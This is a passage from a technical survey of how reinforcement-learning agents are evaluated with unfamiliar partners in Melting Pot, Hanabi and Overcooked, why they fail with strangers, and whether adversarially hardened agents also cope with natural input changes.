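Another approach is to build a set of test partners and keep them out of training. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) compares methods in Overcooked's Counter Circuit by pairing every agent with the same 12 partners, which have different preferences about how to play. Although the agents all face the same test, their average scores still depend on which partners were chosen.

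Melting Pot is the broadest test of this kind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games for two to sixteen players, including competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive ones. The agents under test are called focal players, and the unfamiliar agents around them are called background players. Each test scenario combines a game's map and rules, called its "substrate", with a set of background players. The original version had about 85 scenarios.

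Focal agents can train on a substrate for as long as their designers like, but never with the background players. The main score is the focal per-capita return:

score = total return of the focal players / number of focal players

The ratio of focal to background players varies across scenarios. In "visitor" scenarios, a few focal players join a larger background group and have to fit in with its conventions. In "resident" scenarios, focal players are the majority and have to cope with a few background players. "Universalisation" scenarios fill every position with copies of a single focal policy. Leibo and colleagues compare this variation to a self-driving car maker not knowing whether its cars will be rare or common on the road.

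Reinforcement learning with special rewards produced most of the background players' behaviour, and short programs then combined the learned behaviours. This took far less work than building a new game for each test. In Clean Up, where players must clean a shared river to keep berries growing, one background player cleans only if others do.

To make scores comparable, they set the worst agent's score in each scenario to 0 and the best agent's to 1. The best agent was often one trained directly with that scenario's background players, so it approximated a best response to them. In those cases, another agent's distance from 1 is roughly its rescaled regret. The estimate is rough because the specially trained agents sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. In some competitive games, the background players were so strong that learning from scratch against them was difficult.

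The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. In a version of the stag hunt, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained on their own rewards. The group-reward agents did much worse with unfamiliar players, who took advantage of them because they had learned only to cooperate. In a chemistry game, one type of agent did well in most tests but poorly in universalisation, because individual agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

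*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the collection to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. A 2023 contest used four of the substrates, with 51 scenarios in the final evaluation. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier method. The winner submitted hand-written rules for each substrate and didn't use reinforcement learning.

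The contest ranked teams by their average focal return, which hid how much their results varied between games. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. The average also left out the returns of background players, whom teams with high focal returns often left worse off. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the territory between themselves without lowering their score. The scenarios were also only partly unseen, because teams received scores on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response.

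In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results, using labels for the social skills each scenario required to estimate how well each entry did when a skill was needed and when it wasn't. Higher-scoring entries did particularly well when none of the skills was needed, while some lower-scoring entries appeared better at following conventions and returning favours. Some skills were needed in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those skills are uncertain. Still, a high average score in this contest was weak evidence that an entry cooperated well with strangers.

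The same protocol can produce other statistics. Villin and colleagues report the lowest return and the largest regret across hidden Melting Pot scenarios, as well as the average. The lowest return depends on which partners are in the set, so comparing two agents by it is fair only if both faced the same partners. Finding a worse partner outside the set requires a search, as measuring exploitability does.

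### People and imitations of people

Tests with people are the most direct evidence for an agent meant to work with people, but they are slow, expensive and noisy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired a range of players with unfamiliar partners, who were either one of two AI agents or Hanabi experts with more than 500 hours of play each. All players had random usernames, and the agents paused before each move so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Both agents outscored the experts on average.

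But the average combined results that differed by partner. The agents generally did better than the experts when playing with less experienced players, while the experts did clearly better when playing with other experts. The overall ranking could therefore change with a different mix of partners. The groups were small, so these comparisons had large margins of error.

Researchers also measure things that the score leaves out. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* includes a study of 40 people playing Overcooked, which counted blocked movements per delivery and asked participants to rate how smoothly they had worked together. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. The results helped validate questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seemed.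 Studies like these usually compare averages across participants.

Because such studies are expensive, researchers often use human proxies, which are networks trained to play like people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Their dataset had 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow a shared set of conventions.

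They first trained networks to predict the human player's next move, a technique called behavioural cloning. These imitators were fragile. In self-play, the two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, because a situation missing from the data could lead to one mistake after another. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the human-like policy:

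training loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × divergence from the imitator

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the proxy must stick to the imitator. The finished two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. Their most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did (66% and 71%). They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

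Entrants to the challenge never receive the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games over the internet, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. The leaderboard reports the mean and median scores. Agents trained with Other-Play had a mean of 13.91 out of 25 in two-player games but a median of 19, so a substantial minority of games must have gone very badly. If every game had scored either 19 or 0, about 27% would have been zeros. Reporting the share of failed games would measure this directly.

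Entrants can also have their agents predict human moves, but an agent that predicts people well may not play well with them. Among the two-player entries on the first leaderboard, an agent trained only to imitate the released games made the most accurate predictions but averaged just 2.12 points. The agent with the highest average, 21.04, used no human data and predicted less accurately.

How closely the proxies resemble real partners is still uncertain. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, which they left for future work. The proxies all learned from one community, and there are only two for each number of players. They may also be unusually dependable, since they averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in two-player self-play, whereas people averaged 18.52 in a separate collection of hanab.live games analysed in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying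 Conventions* (2026).

That analysis also found that the human games released to entrants leave out failures. None of the two-player games scored below 13 or ended with all lives lost, and the average was 23.45. An agent that learns from these games gets few examples of how people behave when things go wrong.

It is also unclear how well tests without people predict results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings stay the same with human partners. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent, so that each person's results with the agents can be compared with their results alone.

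### Unit tests for rare failures

Tests with people can easily miss uncommon situations. If a failure occurs in one game out of 1,000, a study of 100 games has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an agent that plays 100,000 games after release will fail this way about 100 times. Knott and colleagues found in early trials that differences between people made it hard to learn anything about robustness from tests with people without very large samples.

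They borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write small "unit tests" for cases that might break a program. Each of their Overcooked tests sets up a specific situation with a partner and checks whether the agent does the sensible thing within a time limit. They ran each test 50 times and used the proportion of successes as the score. The tests fall into three groups:

- State tests put the kitchen in an unusual condition. A finished soup may be sitting on a counter, or the agent may be holding the wrong object. The right response hardly depends on the partner.
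- Partner tests require the agent to respond to what the other chef is doing, for example by moving out of the way when it blocks the partner's path.
- Memory tests use a partner who stands still or acts randomly. The agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's jobs.

To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on a hand-designed planning program. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. But the planner had almost no memory, so an agent can probably pass many of the memory tests without remembering how its partner has behaved.

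The unit tests often led to different conclusions than average reward, which Knott and colleagues measured with 20 partners kept out of training, half of them imitators of people and half versions of the planner. When training games started from situations taken from human play, unit-test scores generally rose, but average reward stayed the same or fell. When agents trained with a mixture of imitators and planners instead of imitators alone, average reward rose and unit-test scores barely changed. Knott and colleagues think this happened because the 20 test partners were also such a mixture. An agent can therefore get a higher average reward with partners kept out of training because it trained with similar ones.

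Unit tests look for rare failures, but their score is an average over situations the designers thought of. The score doesn't measure how often those situations occur in real use, and a perfect score wouldn't rule out failures nobody imagined. Knott and colleagues also left out situations where the right action was unclear. If the other chef is empty-handed, for example, fetching a dish and fetching an onion may both be reasonable, depending on how that partner likes to play. An agent could therefore pass every test and still clash with a partner who follows a different convention, which is the failure cross-play detects.

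## Why do agents trained together fail with strangers?

Two agents that each play well with their own training partners can still fail together. Sometimes both are competent but follow incompatible conventions, like a driver used to the left side of the road meeting one used to the right. Other times the stranger does something harmless, such as leaving a plate on an unusual counter, and the agent stops playing sensibly because it never met that situation in training. Both problems lower cross-play scores, so a low score alone doesn't show which one occurred. Gessler and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that some training runs produce a weak agent.

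### Nine equally good levers

The lever game described earlier isolates the problem of incompatible conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used nine levers that give a reward of 1 for a match and a tenth that gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn the maximum score. Which one they settle on is random, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11.

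More training wouldn't help, because each agent already plays a best response to its training partner. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. Several equilibria are equally good, and a single training run doesn't show which one a stranger has reached.

### How Other-Play removes arbitrary choices

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the levers that give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the lever that gives 0.9 isn't, because that would change the rewards.

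Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest U(π₁, π₂), the expected return when the two play together. Other-Play instead maximises

the average of U(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every symmetry φ

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the relabelling. Suppose that the first player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and the second does so with probability q. The random relabelling spreads the rest of the second player's choices evenly over the other nine levers, whichever one it favoured. The Other-Play score is therefore

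0.9pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/9

This score is highest, at 0.9, when both players always pull the 0.9 lever. A pair that has settled on a lever paying 1 scores only 0.11. In the experiment, with 30 random seeds, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers.

To train a neural network this way, the program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so one player may see red cards where the other sees blue ones. If a pair starts to use a hint about blue to mean "play your first card", the hint will arrive as a different colour in the next game and the convention will fail. The hint's literal meaning stays the same because it still points out the same cards. The ranks keep their labels because a 1 must be played before a 2.

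Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing Hanabi algorithm called SAD. They also tried an extra training task, in which the network predicts whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
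| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores differ by nearly 20 points out of 25. In one pairing of plain SAD agents, the player giving a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card", but the player receiving it took it to mean "play your second card".

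Other-Play removes only the choice between equivalent options. Two agents can still learn that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", since that convention works however the colours are relabelled. One of the Other-Play agents had learned this convention, and it was the worst partner for the agent with the highest cross-play score.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost its last life. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent was an earlier public release, so the two agents may have differed in other ways besides Other-Play. The self-play agent had averaged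 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, which suggests that scoring well in cross-play between seeds is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

The benefit of Other-Play in Hanabi also seems to depend on the set-up. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) added it to three algorithms, and the average cross-play score fell each time. For SAD it fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The other two drops were about 1.6 points each, with standard errors of around 1 point, so they may be due to chance. It is unclear why plain SAD scored so much higher here than in the tests by Hu and colleagues, where it averaged 2.52. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues included pairings between different network designs in their average.

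### What the method assumes

Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder in Overcooked, where Gessler and colleagues note that they depend on the layout of the kitchen. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that Other-Play is the best learning rule two designers could agree on if they can't share labels for the actions. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that Other-Play has only one best solution.

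*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that it can have several. In its counterexample, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. With no labels to go by, both have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

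Two repeaters have an expected total of ½, and so do two switchers. A repeater paired with a switcher has an expected total of −½, because a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second. Both policies are optimal under Other-Play, and both appeared across separate training runs. The same effect might explain part of the gap of more than 8 points that SAD with Other-Play still had in Hanabi. If so, better optimisation alone couldn't close that gap.

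A tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it. Each designer trains several policies, ranks them by a shared rule, and keeps the top one. The rule can be arbitrary. In the experiments, a randomly initialised network assigned a number to each possible course of the game, and every designer used the same random seed. Keeping the top-ranked of up to 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the optimum in two small games.

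This solution is provably optimal, but it defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary random seed could have agreed on an arbitrary lever. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore proposes a stricter version, in which designers may share high-level ideas about how to train agents but no code, parameters or seeds. Wolski and colleagues approximated this version by making 22 implementations of Other-Play. The stricter version has no formal definition yet, because nobody has precisely distinguished high-level ideas from implementation details.

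### Situations that never came up in training

An agent can also fail with a stranger when there is no convention to disagree about. Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. One player sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button the player presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. The second player sees the bulb and guesses the animal, and the team gains or loses 10 points.

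The guesser could always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even. Yet ten pairs trained by self-play did badly when they swapped partners. Each guesser had learned only about the bulbs lit by the button its own partner usually pressed. A guesser trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Knott and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in larger games. Once a policy has found a good way to earn reward, it has little incentive to explore other situations during training. A partner with different habits then leads it into those situations.

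### Overcooked agents with human partners

The best-known evidence about human partners comes from Carroll and colleagues, and it probably mixes the two causes. They recorded about 16 games between people for each Overcooked layout, divided the games into two sets, and trained a model to imitate the players in each set. One model was used as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

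Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. An agent trained with the first imitator did clearly better with the stand-in. The stand-in's mistakes don't fully explain the shortfall, because an agent trained with the stand-in scored far higher. Agents from a small population that had trained together struggled in much the same way as the self-play agents.

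Carroll and colleagues then assigned each of 60 people to one of the three kinds of agent, and each person played all five layouts. The agent trained with an imitator earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It was ahead in three layouts and about level with the better of the other two agents in the rest.

This analysis left out 41 games. In many of them, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. Excluding such players seems reasonable in a test of ordinary cooperation, but with those games included, the difference from the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

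Some failures seemed to come from unfamiliar situations. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. Other failures seemed to come from conflicting conventions. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually moved as if both chefs would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in because people could work around such habits.

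They also considered whether training with an imitator helped only because imitators behave more randomly and so lead the agent into more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program's score also dropped sharply when it was paired with the stand-in in two layouts. The program worked out a new near-optimal plan at every step, so no situation was unfamiliar to it. However, it planned as if its partner would move optimally, and people are much slower than an optimal partner.

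Later results make the role of human data less certain. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested new agents with the human models from Carroll and colleagues. Agents trained with a varied population of artificial partners, and no human data, averaged about 161 in both positions of Coordination Ring. The best previously published scores were 92.7 and 107.3. Some of that improvement came from a better implementation, and these human models reproduce only a narrow part of how people play. Still, an agent can apparently do well with a human model without training on human data.

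### How much of the gap is unfamiliarity?

Gessler and colleagues tried to separate the causes by showing agents more situations without letting them learn each other's conventions. They trained ten agents per layout. At intervals, they paired all the agents with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. Each agent therefore practised in situations that strangers had created, but always with its own partner.

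| Layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting states reduced the gap from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliarity. The results support this well in Forced Coordination but less so in Coordination Ring, where about 60% of the gap remained, some of it possibly because the agents disagreed about which way to go round.

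Agents may still fail with strangers in the two layouts with almost no gap. When Gessler and colleagues played with the publicly available agents from the 2019 study in Cramped Room, they could make the agents stop working by putting plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Agents from different seeds may play too similarly to expose this weakness.

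Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which the chefs see only their surroundings. Often only one of them can see which recipe to cook, and the other has to work it out from signals or actions. In one simple layout, self-play agents scored 154 with their partners and −55 with strangers, because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17. Recordings showed agents using arbitrary signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger doesn't know what these signals mean and can't learn it from more experience of unusual kitchens.

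The remedy helped more in a layout where a chef could learn the recipe by watching which ingredients its partner put in the pot. There, it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Other-Play, which treated the ingredients as the interchangeable labels, improved cross-play in most of the new layouts, but its best cross-play score in any of them was 62.

### Agents with a favourite place

Conventions and unfamiliar situations can also reinforce each other. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. The reward rose when every landmark had an agent close to it and fell when agents collided. Each agent could see where the landmarks and the other agents were.

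Each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one training run, the third agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the games in which the team covered all three. Matiisen and colleagues then replaced its two partners with simple programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark. When the programs left the agent's favourite free, the team succeeded in 78% of games. When they left one of the other landmarks free, the team succeeded in 5% or 2%, depending on which. The original team had succeeded in 48%, so the programs were better partners than the trained agents only when they left the third agent's favourite free.

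Because the agents followed a convention about who goes to which landmark, the agent had almost no practice at finding its usual landmark occupied and going elsewhere, which it would need to do with other partners.

Matiisen and colleagues tried an existing remedy, training an ensemble of policies for each of the three positions to give every agent more varied partners. This improved results with trained partners but didn't close the gap with the fixed programs, probably because different policies for the same position can still follow the same division of landmarks. The ensemble varied the details of the partners' behaviour, but the agents needed practice with partners who took different landmarks.

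Shuffling the order of the agents worked better. Each agent's observation listed the other two in a fixed order, so a network could rely on the first one always going to the same place. Matiisen and colleagues randomised the order in every episode, so the network could no longer rely on this. The success rate was then about the same with trained partners and with the fixed programs. The method is similar to Other-Play, but it relabels the players instead of the actions.

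### Similar partners get similar scores

If agents fail because a new partner behaves differently from the old one, their scores should depend on how different the two partners are. Yu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi with 30 agents, ten from each of three algorithms. They paired every agent with every other and with itself, making 900 combinations, and ran 10,000 games for each. While an agent played with a new partner, they checked what its training partner would have done in the same positions:

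similarity = the share of the new partner's decisions where the training partner would have chosen the same action

Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with similarity. The correlation ranged from 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the algorithm, so similarity statistically accounts for roughly 76% to 82% of the variation in scores.

The correlation fits both causes, because a partner who acts differently may be following another convention, creating unfamiliar situations, or both. Poor play may also explain some of the correlation, because a game that goes badly reaches odd positions in which any two networks are more likely to disagree, and this lowers the measured similarity. The correlation can't hold in every game. In the guessing game with the bulbs, a partner who presses a different button does no harm to a guesser that has learned to check for odd and even numbers.

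### Telling the causes apart without an attacker

These failures can occur without an adversary. Both players in the lever game are rewarded for choosing the same lever, yet they choose different ones eight times out of nine. A partner who leaves plates on the counters may be trying to help. The failures therefore lower an agent's average score with ordinary partners, so testers can detect them without searching for an unusually harmful partner.

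One useful test is to change the partner's convention mid-game and see whether the agent recovers. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) does this with a five-lever game. Players earn 1 each time they pick the same lever, and must use all five levers before repeating any. Each programmed partner cycles through the levers in its own fixed order. The game has no physical environment for players to disrupt, so nearly all the difficulty lies in working out the partner's order.

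Agents trained in pairs scored 48.75 out of 50 with their training partners and 13.80 with partners from other runs. Random play scores 10. Other agents trained with 60 different programmed partners and averaged 35.03 with 60 unseen ones. When the partner changed every 50 steps, they adapted to each new one. Both groups used the same kind of network, which had memory and took the agent's own last action and reward as extra inputs. Memory alone wasn't enough for the agents trained in pairs, because they had never needed to work out what a partner was doing.

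In a second game, one player had to learn what the other's signals meant. The agents again adapted after switching partners, but more slowly than they had to their first partner. Charakorn and colleagues think this is because the network's memory is blank at the start only with the first partner.

If an agent recovers, it must still be able to play competently in the position the mismatch produced, so the convention was the obstacle. If it doesn't recover, it may be unable to learn a new convention, or it may be unable to play well in an unfamiliar situation.

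Bringing back a partner who follows the original convention can help show whether a team failed because its conventions clashed or because it reached an unfamiliar state. In Overcooked, an evaluator could let a stranger play until the team stops scoring, then swap in the agent's training partner and leave the kitchen as it is. If the team starts serving soup again, the clash of conventions probably caused the failure; if not, the state of the kitchen is the more likely cause. The evaluator would have to clear the memory of any network that has one, because a record of the stranger's behaviour is also unfamiliar input. A hand-written partner with the same convention would be a safer substitute, since the training partner may handle a disordered kitchen as badly as the agent does.

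## Does hardening an agent against altered inputs help it elsewhere?

Hardening an agent means training it to act well while an adversary interferes with it, usually by altering its observations. Experiments mostly show that a hardened agent copes better with other changes, such as a new camera, a worn-out motor or an unfamiliar partner, only when they resemble the change it trained against, which suggests that robustness is not a single skill.

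### How a tiny change alters an action

A policy network turns an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, into a score for each action. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower some chosen quantity and how strongly. Huang and colleagues took a method for fooling image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method, and applied it to agents. The chosen quantity is a loss that grows as the network becomes less inclined to take the action it currently prefers. The attack shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

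altered observation = true observation + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, so no pixel changes by more than ε.

Such small shifts can matter because their effects add up. Suppose an action's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with every weight either +w or −w. This is a fair approximation near one observation, because deep networks are often close to linear over large ranges. The agents that Huang and colleagues attacked saw four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The attack moves every number by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by 28,224 × εw. Random noise of the same size moves some numbers in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so most of its effect cancels. Its typical effect is √28,224 × εw, or 168εw, so in this simple model the attack is 168 times as strong as the noise.

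Real networks are less uniform, but the difference is still large. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with a gradient attack on an agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, and noise of up to 0.05 did a lot. The gradient attack worked with changes of only 0.001. Huang and colleagues found that deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action and pick the highest, were easier to fool than two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly.

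### How errors build up over an episode

One wrong action is often harmless. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can move back in the next. But if the attack continues, it can spoil the correction too. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct moves in a row to reach the ball, and the attack independently spoils each move with 5% probability. The agent reaches the ball only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Wrong actions also change the true state of the game and may lead the agent into positions it never met in training and would handle badly even without an attacker.

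The timing of alterations matters as well as their frequency. When Kos and Song altered every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, the attack had little effect. They then altered frames only when the network's estimate of its future reward was high, which usually meant that the agent was about to score. This attack did far more damage with about 120 alterations per episode. They also found that calculating an alteration once and reusing it for the next nine frames worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame, which reduces the computation an attacker needs.

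### What the main defences guarantee

The simplest defence is to continue training on altered observations. Kos and Song did this with random noise and with gradient attacks, then froze the agent and attacked it again. It resisted the gradient attack, even when the alterations were much larger or smaller than those used in retraining. This defence is not guaranteed to work against other attacks, and Kos and Song warn that slower ones, which search harder for a harmful alteration, might still succeed. They also mapped the actions that the network chose for small variations on a single frame. After retraining, the map seemed even more fragmented, and very similar variations still led to different actions.

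A more ambitious defence penalises the network during training if an allowed alteration could change its action. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the theory of altered observations described earlier, applied this to a deep Q-network and called the result SA-DDQN. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, sets out the penalty. Let a* be the action that the network prefers when it sees the true observation, and let Q(ŝ, a) be its estimate of the return from action a when it sees ŝ instead. Then:

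penalty = the largest Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), over every other action a and every ŝ within ε of the true observation

If this number is negative, no allowed alteration can change the agent's choice in that state. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by a set margin, so it does not train the network to widen the lead further.

RADIAL, a later method, calculates a lower and an upper bound on each action's estimated return, because there are too many allowed observations to check one by one, and penalises overlap between the ranges. Suppose that, for alterations within ε, the bounds are 4.1 and 4.6 for braking and 3.5 and 4.0 for accelerating. The agent will then brake whichever of these alterations the attacker makes. If the upper bound for accelerating were 4.3, the ranges would overlap and the bounds would no longer guarantee braking, although there might be no single observation that made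 accelerating look better.

Passing such a check is much stronger evidence than surviving an attack, because it covers every alteration within ε, including those from attacks nobody has invented. If every state the agent reaches in an episode passes, the agent acts exactly as it would on true observations, so the attack doesn't reduce its total reward. The penalty only makes passing more likely, so someone still has to check each state. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes larger than ε or show that the chosen action is good. For example, the agent that always plays L in the earlier lamp example would pass every check because it ignores its observations.

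Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to push a simulated robot off balance, without altering the robot's observations. The robot's own network and this adversary learned in turns, and the adversary earned reward when the robot did badly. If training reached an exact equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the robot would be guaranteed a minimum expected return against any allowed push. Alternating training may not reach that equilibrium, so support for this defence comes from experiments.

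In those experiments, the hardened robots also generally did better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or the friction of the ground differed from training. Pinto and colleagues had expected this because unexpected friction acts on a robot much like an extra force. The hardened robots lost little or nothing in normal conditions. The best hardened policy scored 5,854 against the ordinary policy's 5,418 for a walking robot and 5,444 against 5,093 for a running one, and it was within about 1% of the ordinary policy on the other three tasks.

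Comparisons between defences depend on which attacks the testers try. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence were usually not the best against another, so testing with a single version could make a weak defence look strong. The paper also tests every agent against more than 2,300 attackers of three types and reports the average over the most damaging share of them.

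### Hardened Atari agents under ordinary changes

Korkmaz tested whether SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents also cope with changes to the picture that nobody designed to fool them. The ordinary agents for comparison were double deep Q-networks without the extra penalties. There were six changes: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a slight change of perspective, blurring, a rotation of a few degrees, and a shift of one or two pixels. Korkmaz measured the harm as

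impact = (normal score − score after the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

so 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse.

Ordinary agents turned out to be fragile. In the game BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. A gradient-based attack designed for the agent had an impact of 0.982. Korkmaz then applied changes of the same size to the hardened agents in two games:

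| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blurring | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
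| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These numbers don't support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust than hardened ones. Nearly every agent collapsed. The ordinary agents' largest advantage was 0.038, for compression artefacts in Pong, while blurring in BankHeist barely affected SA-DDQN but made the ordinary agent fail. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the ordinary agents, since Korkmaz reused the settings from the earlier tests on ordinary agents without adjusting them to harm the hardened ones.

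The evidence for the conclusion comes from further tests that varied the size of the changes to brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, the impact on the hardened agent was close to 1, while the ordinary agent lost almost nothing. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, the bottom of that range is a change of about 1%. Korkmaz reports that ordinary agents did better across a wide range of sizes. These results are compatible with those in the table, because the changes there were large enough to ruin almost any agent and so could not reveal a difference that appears with milder ones.

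Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient attacks mostly add fine detail to a picture, whereas a brightness change affects the whole picture evenly, so training a network to resist one may leave it exposed to the other. The blurring results don't fully fit this explanation. Blurring removes fine detail, and it barely affected SA-DDQN in BankHeist, but RADIAL's performance collapsed there even though it had been trained to resist the same kind of alteration.

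The study gives good evidence that resisting tiny pixel changes doesn't make an agent robust to natural ones. The evidence that hardening makes agents worse is weaker, because the table compares hardened and ordinary agents in only two games and the result depends on the size of the change. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion, but it is also by Korkmaz, and there appears to be no independent replication or published reply. Part of the disagreement is over what the designers promised. In the 2024 survey, Korkmaz writes that they claimed certified robustness to natural noise as well as to attacks. Such a certificate can cover natural noise only if the noise stays within ε.

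### Thirteen disturbances to a team

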